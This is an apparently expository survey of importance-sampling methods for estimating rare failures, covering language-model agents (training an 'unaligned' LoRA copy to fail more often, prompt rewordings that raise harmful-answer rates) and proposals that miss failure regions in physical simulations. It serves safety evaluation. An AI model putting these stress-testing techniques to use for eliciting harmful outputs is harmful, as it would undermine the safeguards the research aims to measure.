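An AI agent built on a language model can fail without an external disturbance such as a gust or sensor error, because its outputs are partly random. The model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program draws the token at random from them. The same agent with the same instructions might complete a task safely a million times and delete a database on the next run. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often such failures happen by sampling outputs from a copy of the model that they have altered to fail more often.

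In this setting, the nominal distribution p is the tested model itself, and the proposal q is the altered copy. Engineers can compute p exactly, so this avoids the error from fitting a nominal distribution to recorded traffic, but they need access to the model's parameters.

### Importance weights over token sequences

For a fixed prompt, each model assigns a probability to every token given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole output is the product of these, so an output of L tokens has the importance weight

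w(y) = [p(y₁)/q(y₁)] × [p(y₂|y₁)/q(y₂|y₁)] × … × [p(y_L|y₁, …, y_(L−1))/q(y_L|y₁, …, y_(L−1))].

The rest of the estimate works as before. If an agent calls outside tools, the tools' replies have the same probability under both models, so these probabilities cancel in the importance weight.

Small differences between the models compound over a long output. If the ratio of their probabilities is 1.05 at each of 200 tokens, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A large factor does no harm if it is the same for all failures. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the ideal proposal makes every failing output a billion times as likely, which over 50 tokens is an average increase of 51% per token. But the factor can differ between failures, and this causes problems. If one failing output has a ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens and another has 1/1.05, their weights differ by a factor of 300 million.

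Random variation compounds more slowly, as it does along a diffusion model's denoising path. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, an estimate over 200 tokens needs about 1.6 times as many failing outputs as with equal weights. If the standard deviation is 0.2, it needs about 3,000 times as many.

### How the altered copy learns to fail

Yang and colleagues leave the original parameters fixed and add small trainable matrices to the model's layers, a standard technique called LoRA. They train these for 300 rounds. In each round, the program draws 128 outputs from the current copy and adjusts it to increase the average of

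S(y) − λR(y).

The first term, the surrogate S, rewards progress towards failure. If failure means that a certain token appears, S is the average log-probability that the copy assigns to that token across all positions. This gives a training signal even when the token has never appeared. The program takes gradients through the copy's probabilities with the sampled text held fixed, so it does not need gradients of the test that decides whether an output failed.

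The second term keeps the weights stable. At each position, R adds the reverse KL divergence between the copy's next-token distribution and the original's, over the whole vocabulary. This term also applies to safe outputs, so it keeps the copy close to the original before the first failure appears. In one trial, the team instead computed a penalty on outputs from the original model. Those outputs almost never included a failure, and the penalty did not stop the copy from concentrating on a few possible failures.

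The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ was fixed too low, the copy concentrated on a few failing outputs and the estimates were far too low. When it was fixed too high, the copy seldom failed. The program therefore adjusts λ after every round using the effective sample size ratio, which is 1 when all weights are equal and 1/n when one of n weights dominates. It raises λ if the ratio is below a target and lowers it otherwise. Until a tenth of the outputs fail, the ratio is computed over the whole batch and the target is 0.005. After that, it is computed over the failures only and the target is 0.1.

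The published settings limit this feedback. The ratio for 128 outputs cannot fall below 1/128, or 0.0078, so in the first stage the rule can only lower λ. In the second stage it can raise λ by at most 0.1% per round. The good results may come as much from a sensible starting value and a gradual reduction in λ as from the feedback.

### Tests with reference probabilities

The team tested two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. GPT-2 continued the phrase "Once upon a time" for 10, 30 or 50 tokens, and Gemma-2 wrote the first 10 tokens of a story. The 319 events were stand-ins for failures, from three families:

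- 246 events in which one particular token appears, with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹
- 10 events in which three particular tokens all appear, either in a set order or in any order
- 63 events in which a simple classifier rates the text as profane with more than a given confidence.

Counting a 10⁻⁹ event to within 10% would take about 10¹¹ ordinary outputs. For single tokens, the team instead added up the probability that the original model gave the token at each position until it appeared, so every ordinary output contributes to the reference probability, even if the token never appears in it. With about a million outputs, the standard error was 0.7% for the rarest 50-token event on GPT-2 and 1.3% for the rarest Gemma-2 event. Errors in the reference probabilities were 7 to 9% for the rarest three-token events and 15 to 18% for the rarest profanity events on 10-token outputs, which were estimated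 by plain counting.

With this calculation, about 220 ordinary outputs would be enough to estimate the probability of the rarest 50-token event to within 50%, so estimating how often a token appears does not require an altered copy. These events are useful because their probabilities are known. No such calculation is available for an event such as "the agent deleted important data".

Yang and colleagues mostly report how many outputs each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference. This is a loose standard, which plain simulation meets after about 3/P_F outputs, when it has a 95% chance of having produced at least one failure. In the table of typical results, the time saving includes training, and a value below 1 means plain simulation was faster. The savings for Gemma-2 and for profanity are calculated from the published timings.

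| Event | Probability | Plain outputs | Outputs from altered copy | Time saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, GPT-2, 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |
| One token, GPT-2, 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| One token, Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 135 million | 1,445 | about 2,400 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order, GPT-2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
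| "the", "was", "connect" in any order, GPT-2 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| "the", "was", "and" in any order, GPT-2 | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 0.007 |
| Profanity, GPT-2, 10 tokens | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 34,858 | 64 | about 0.8 |
| Profanity, Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 47,311 | 384 | about 0.9 |

The savings are very large for single tokens with probabilities below 10⁻⁷. Training takes as long as generating about 50,000 plain outputs, so at this accuracy it is worthwhile only for probabilities below about 6 × 10⁻⁵. None of the profanity events is that rare, and plain simulation was also faster on six of the ten three-token events. If a team wanted more precise estimates, training would be worthwhile for more common events as well.

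Accuracy was modest with very few outputs. For the 60 GPT-2 events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 128 outputs from the trained copy typically gave estimates within a factor of 15 in 95% of repetitions.

### Baselines and failed cases

For the cross-entropy baselines, the team searched for a single vector to add to the model's internal activations or to its output scores. On 50-token outputs, these baselines gave no measurable gain over plain simulation. The team also trained the same kinds of vector with the new objective. As the accuracy requirement tightened, these restricted versions lost more of their advantage than the full method did, which suggests that the full method's extra flexibility helps.

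The team also tested the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a score to guide Markov chains through possible outputs. With 38% more computing time than the altered copy, this method was about as accurate on the two most common of five events but found no examples of the other three, which had probabilities of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ or less.

Iterative unalignment failed to beat plain simulation on 5 of 235 single-token events and 3 of 47 profanity events, even without counting training time. The averages in the table can hide such cases. For the ten events with 50-token outputs, the method needed an average of 1,103 outputs. Training the copy and drawing that many should take about 1,100 seconds, but the reported average time is 2,235 seconds. Both averages are geometric, and both would fit if nine events needed about 320 outputs each and the tenth needed 70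 million, nearly as many as plain simulation.

In another test, with a token whose probability was about 10⁻¹⁰, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, as they would be if the method had missed a failure region. This was still the method's best result by average squared error, because an underestimate can't be off by more than 100% of the true value. The team therefore measured errors on a logarithmic scale.

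The surrogate determines which failures the copy learns to produce. Yang and colleagues trained a copy to write "connect" and then used it for events that also allowed other tokens or required additional ones. The errors grew in both cases. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest that the surrogate could reward the delete command alone. The copy would then also make harmless attempts, which only waste runs. But an agent can also destroy data by overwriting it, and this surrogate might never lead the copy to that failure.

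### Longer outputs and realistic failures

None of these tests involved an agent. The models used no tools, and their longest output was 50 tokens, while an agent's task can run to thousands. Over 10,000 tokens, if the logarithm of each token's ratio varied by as little as about 0.01, the uneven weights would nearly triple the number of failing outputs needed. The results for 10 to 50 tokens do not show whether training can keep the variation that small.

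Using the altered model for only part of the output limits the importance weights. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a model more harmful by adding a vector to its activations, then switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens, so the probability ratio for every later token is exactly 1. This suits failures that depend on how an answer begins, such as complying with a harmful request, but probably not a mistake late in a long task.

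Angell and colleagues tested larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, on realistic harmful requests. Their method matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. However, they based their reference estimates on 10,000 plain samples per request, so they could not verify probabilities much below 10⁻⁴. Yang and colleagues did not compare their own method with this one because Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the failure. But Yang and colleagues' method had a comparable advantage in these tests, because each surrogate closely matched its event.

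A proposal trained for one definition of failure may not suit another. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true probability of a toxic story from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. When they reused samples from two learned proposals, one of them the activation-steering method, the estimates were about 60% too low. Their own method draws every token from the original model and makes extra copies of promising partial outputs. Its best versions came within 2% of the true probability, but in their main comparison it was at most 2.2 times as efficient as plain simulation. They did not test iterative unalignment.

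Researchers also disagree about whether it is reasonable to require a surrogate. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue that most real failures either happen or don't, and that a signal of progress has to be designed separately for each one. Their benchmark therefore gives each method only a pass-or-fail result for each output. On 21 tasks with a small Qwen model, no method was both efficient and faithful to the true mix of failures, and no training method from earlier papers clearly beat collecting real failures and fine-tuning on them. They did not test iterative unalignment. Yang and colleagues reply, in effect, that a surrogate need only reward something that every failure requires. This requirement is weaker, but an engineer still has to know what all the failures have in common.

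### Failures caused by unusual inputs

All of these estimates apply to one prompt. In use, an agent receives many prompts, and its overall failure probability is the average over them. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 leads to failure in 1% of runs, and every other prompt does so in one run in a billion. The overall probability is then about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the figure for a typical prompt.

Ordinary rewording can cause differences this large. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷. For the worst of 25 rewordings, they estimated 0.19. The first probability is too small to check with 10,000 plain outputs, but even if its true value were 10⁻⁴, the rewording would have raised it 1,900-fold.

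Other researchers vary the input and remove the randomness from the output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes importance sampling over inputs to estimate how often a chosen token becomes the model's top prediction. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues use subset simulation to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). Their method needs only the model's replies, so they could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generate prompts by turning random numbers into tokens and warn that the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour happens in real use.

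An estimate for real use would have to account for randomness in both the prompts and the model's outputs. The importance weight would gain one more factor, the ratio of the prompt's nominal probability to its probability under the proposal. Engineers know the model's output probabilities exactly, but they would have to estimate the distribution of prompts from records of past use, with the same risk of error as a traffic model fitted to recordings.

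## Checking a learned proposal for failure regions it missed

A proposal learns only from the failures found during training, whether the random inputs are gusts, traffic or text. In the earlier two-region example, a missed region made nearly every estimate 20% too low, with an error bar of about 1%. Engineers can look for such gaps in several ways, which take very different amounts of effort. They can also settle for an upper bound on the failure probability, though this may require assumptions about the shape of the failure set.

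### Effective sample size

The most common check uses the runs that produced the estimate. If zᵢ is the importance weight of run i when it fails and zero when it is safe, the effective sample size is

ESS = (Σ zᵢ)² / Σ zᵢ².

A low effective sample size means that a few heavily weighted failures dominate the estimate, so the proposal fits badly in a region it does sample. Because the effective sample size is computed only from the samples drawn, a high value does not rule out failure regions that the proposal missed.

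*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a simple case. The input x is standard normal, and failure means x ≥ γ or x ≤ −kγ, with k between 0 and 3. The proposal is a normal distribution centred on γ, so it covers only the upper region. Unless the number of runs n is enormous, the estimate approaches the probability of the upper region alone. The ratio n/ESS stays close to a value that grows only in proportion to γ, as it would if the lower region did not exist.

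With γ = 4 and k = 1, the estimate is half the true value, yet 10,000 runs give an effective sample size of about 1,800 and a reported error of about 2%. If the lower threshold is −3 instead of −4, both statistics stay the same, but the true value is 44 times the estimate.

### Repeated training and heavy-tailed exploration

Engineers can also train the proposal several times from different random seeds and compare the estimates. This can reveal a missed region if some runs find it and others don't. Five runs will all miss a region only 3% of the time if each has a 50% chance of missing it, but 95% of the time if each has a 99% chance. When all five miss it, their estimates agree even though each leaves out the region. The F-16 estimates from latent-space search were 61% too low but varied by only 0.1 percentage points.

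A test by Gao and Karniadakis shows both situations. It has two inputs and three failure regions, one of them easy to overlook. In its hardest setting, the failure probability is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, and the most isolated region accounts for about 23% of it. The table gives results from 50 repetitions, with 1,000 simulations in each round of fitting.

| Proposal | Error of the average estimate | Variation between repetitions | Average rounds |
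|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed, 3 components | 24% | 7% | 3.7 |
| Light-tailed, 6 components | 31% | 32% | 5.0 |
| Heavy-tailed exploration | 8% | 15% | 2.2 |

The three-component proposal's error almost equals the isolated region's share, so nearly every repetition probably missed that region. An engineer who saw only the 7% variation would have had little reason for concern. Doubling the number of components did not help.

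The third method starts with samples drawn only from a heavy-tailed distribution, which reaches far beyond nominal conditions, and gradually replaces them with samples from the fitted light-tailed one. Its results are consistent with about 64% of repetitions finding the isolated region. In that case, the average would be 8% too low, and the difference between finding and missing the region would alone cause a variation of 12%. The greater disagreement between repetitions is useful here because it shows that some found something the others missed.

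Very heavy tails waste too many samples when there are many inputs, as the Cauchy samples in FAMIS do. Gao and Karniadakis therefore make the tails lighter as the number of inputs grows, which weakens the exploration. With their settings, about 13% of the heavy-tailed samples lie more than twice the typical distance from the centre when there are two inputs, but only 0.04% do when there are 100.

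### Failures found by another method

A more direct check is to collect failures with a different search method and compute the proposal's density at each one. If the proposal is a flow, computing these densities takes no further simulation.

In the two-region example, a single held-out failure from region B would show that the estimate cannot be trusted, because that failure's weight of 0.2 is about 25,000 times that of a typical failure in region A. Coverage scores for generated failures, such as the 0.80 at the simulated intersection, are a looser version of this check.

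The second search must have different blind spots from the first. Two methods that follow the same safety score through successively easier thresholds may miss the same isolated fault. A search that starts from engineers' knowledge of the software, or from incident reports, is more likely to find it.

Comparing estimates from different methods can also help, because missing a failure region usually makes an estimate too low. In a driving test with no known answer, Arief and colleagues got stable estimates from a single Gaussian and from multilevel splitting, but higher ones from a 64-component mixture. They took this as evidence that the stable estimates were too low. The mixture's estimates could also have been too low, because it may have missed regions too.

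### Nominal runs kept aside

Engineers can check for missed failure regions without relying on any search by simulating conditions drawn from the nominal distribution. They first define an unexpected failure, for example as one whose importance weight under the trained proposal exceeds a fixed limit, then simulate n nominal conditions and count the unexpected failures.

If such failures have a total probability b, the chance of seeing none is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

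b ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A count of zero is useless for estimating a rare event's probability, as *Safe Start* (2026) notes, but it still gives an upper bound. For a count of zero in 100,000 nominal runs, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁵. That many runs would have exposed the estimate that was 44 times too low, because about 135 of them would have been unexpected failures.

To rule out a region as small as B, which has probability 2 × 10⁻⁶, engineers would need 3/(2 × 10⁻⁶), or about 1.5 million, nominal runs without an unexpected failure. The proposal needed only 2,000 runs for its estimate. On this system, 1.5 million nominal runs would produce about 15 failures, enough to estimate the failure probability to within about 26% without any proposal. If the missed region had probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the check would take 15 billion runs.

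Without further assumptions, importance sampling cannot guarantee finding a missed region in fewer runs than plain sampling. The proposal and the nominal distribution each have a total probability of one, so the proposal cannot be denser everywhere. For any proposal, some set of conditions with nominal probability b has a probability of at most b under the proposal. If the missed region could be anywhere, it could be that set, and finding it would take at least as many runs as plain sampling.

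### Upper bounds from a monotone failure set

Engineers can check for missed regions with less computation if they assume that failures have a certain structure. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that a failure remains a failure when any of its inputs becomes more extreme. For example, if gusts of 3 and 4 in successive seconds crash a drone, gusts of 3.5 and 4 must crash it too.

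If a run is safe, all milder conditions are therefore safe too. With two inputs, a safe run at (3, 4) certifies the whole rectangle between the origin and that point. Deep-PrAE uses all conditions outside the certified rectangles as an outer approximation of the failure set. This approximation contains every failure and some safe conditions, so its probability is an upper bound on P_F.

1. Simulate a few thousand conditions from any rare-event search, and label each one safe or failed.
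2. Train a neural network to classify conditions as safe or failing.
3. Adjust the classifier's threshold until every condition it labels safe lies inside a certified rectangle.
4. Find the dominating points of the remaining set. Each is the most likely condition in its part of the set. Because the network's boundary consists of flat pieces, an optimisation program can search for all of these points.
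5. Centre a Gaussian on each dominating point, and use the mixture as the proposal to estimate the probability of the remaining set.

The last step needs no simulator runs, because the classifier determines whether a sample belongs to the set. The bound remains valid even if the search in step 1 missed some failures, because conditions count as dangerous until a safe run certifies them. Missing data therefore raise the bound rather than lowering it, as they would an ordinary estimate.

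Arief and colleagues prove a relaxed efficiency certificate. For any chosen ε and δ, the estimate falls below (1 − ε)P_F with probability at most δ, where P_F is the true failure probability, and the number of runs needed grows only as a power of log(1/P_F). The certificate doesn't limit overestimation, so the estimate can be far above P_F.

### How conservative the bounds are

The 2020 and 2021 papers report four experiments between them.

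| Test | Inputs | Total runs | Other methods | Deep-PrAE upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-region problem | 2 | 30,000 | Single Gaussian about 50% too low, splitting 30–40% too low | Above the true value |
| Outside of a ball | 5 | various | Mixtures of 25 to 75 Gaussians too low | Above the true value |
| Random walk | 10 | 30,000 | Plain Monte Carlo, 15% error after a million runs | Up to 2.5 times the true value |
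| Car following another car | 15 | 10,000 | Single Gaussian and splitting probably too low | True value unknown |

In one setting of the two-region problem, the failure probability was 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The single Gaussian missed half the failure probability, but its reported error was still mostly below 5%. A mixture of two Gaussians performed well.

A factor of 2.5 would be acceptable in return for a guarantee, but there are reasons to doubt that the bounds are always this tight. Arief and colleagues also tested a simpler version that uses the certified rectangles without a neural network. In the two-input problem, its upper bounds were up to two orders of magnitude higher than those of Deep-PrAE. But step 3 makes the Deep-PrAE set contain the simpler version's set, so the Deep-PrAE set cannot have a lower probability if both versions start from the same runs.

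Arief and colleagues attribute the gap to the large number of dominating points in the simpler version, whose relative error exceeded 500%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because an unbiased estimate exceeds 100 times its average at most 1% of the time. The program may not have enforced step 3 exactly, or step 5 may have underestimated the probability of the learned set. The published bounds were still above the true value in this test.

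The certified region is also hard to extend when there are many inputs. Suppose a system has 15 standard normal inputs and fails when their sum passes a threshold, which happens with probability 10⁻⁵. The failure set is monotone, but a volume calculation shows that it would still take at least 890,000 safe runs, even ideally placed, to bring the upper bound on the failure probability down to 10⁻³, which is 100 times the true value. Far fewer runs could suffice if only one or two inputs mattered.

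The driving test had 15 inputs and 10,000 runs. Arief and colleagues state that about 1,000 runs would be enough to assess whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸, with a relative error of around 1%. The 1% measures the sampling error of the bound, not its distance from the true crash rate. A valid bound that low seems hard to reach with so few runs unless crashes depend on very few of the inputs.

The monotonicity assumption is another weak point. Arief and colleagues describe their problem as close to monotone, and the crash sets looked monotone when they plotted crashes against pairs of inputs with the others held fixed. A real system could easily violate the assumption, for example if harder braking by the lead car slows both cars and makes a later emergency stop harmless. If a software fault occurs only at moderate inputs, a safe run at more extreme inputs would wrongly certify the faulty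 conditions as safe, and the bound could be too low without any sign of it. Arief and colleagues suggest learning a latent space in which the failures become monotone, but leave this to future work.

### Bounds without an assumed shape

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, obtain an upper bound for a failure set of any shape. They explore the conditions with a Gaussian process, enclose the predicted failures in a polytope, and sample from a defensive mixture of this polytope and the nominal distribution. With a nominal share ε, no weight exceeds 1/ε, and with a probability of at least 1 − β,

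P_F ≤ P̂_F + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3ε(N − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The second term shrinks when the proposal fits well. The third depends only on the settings and the number of runs, and it covers failures that no sample has reached.

In a test on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, using a million runs, a nominal share of 85% and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling and a reference probability of about 0.0137. The bound held even though some failures lay outside the learned polytope. In a car-braking test with a failure probability of 0.00845, the gap between the bound and the true value shrank roughly as 1/N, compared with roughly 1/√N for the bound from plain sampling.

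Both failure probabilities were around 1%, large enough that the third term matters little. In the two-region example, at 95% confidence and with 2,000 runs, half of them nominal, that term alone is 0.0086, or 860 times the true failure probability. Reducing it to 2 × 10⁻⁶ would take 8.6 million runs, more than the 1.5 million nominal runs in the simpler check. The bound is therefore most useful for failures that are uncommon but not extremely rare.

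### The case for flexible proposals

Any search with a limited budget can miss a failure region, whether or not it uses a neural network, and the older methods in these tests often did. Helal and Elvira argue that a mixture of flows can cover curved, separated failure regions with fewer components than a Gaussian mixture. Researchers who favour learned proposals can therefore say that engineers should compare a flow with the Gaussian they would otherwise use, rather than with a proposal that misses nothing.

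In the ball problem, where failures surround the nominal conditions on every side, Arief and colleagues found that adding Gaussians to the mixture reduced the underestimate. But in the three-region test, doubling the number of components did not help, while broader exploration did. A more flexible final fit, such as the flow refinement used by Lorek and colleagues, also cannot learn about a region that the search never reached, because it has no samples from there.
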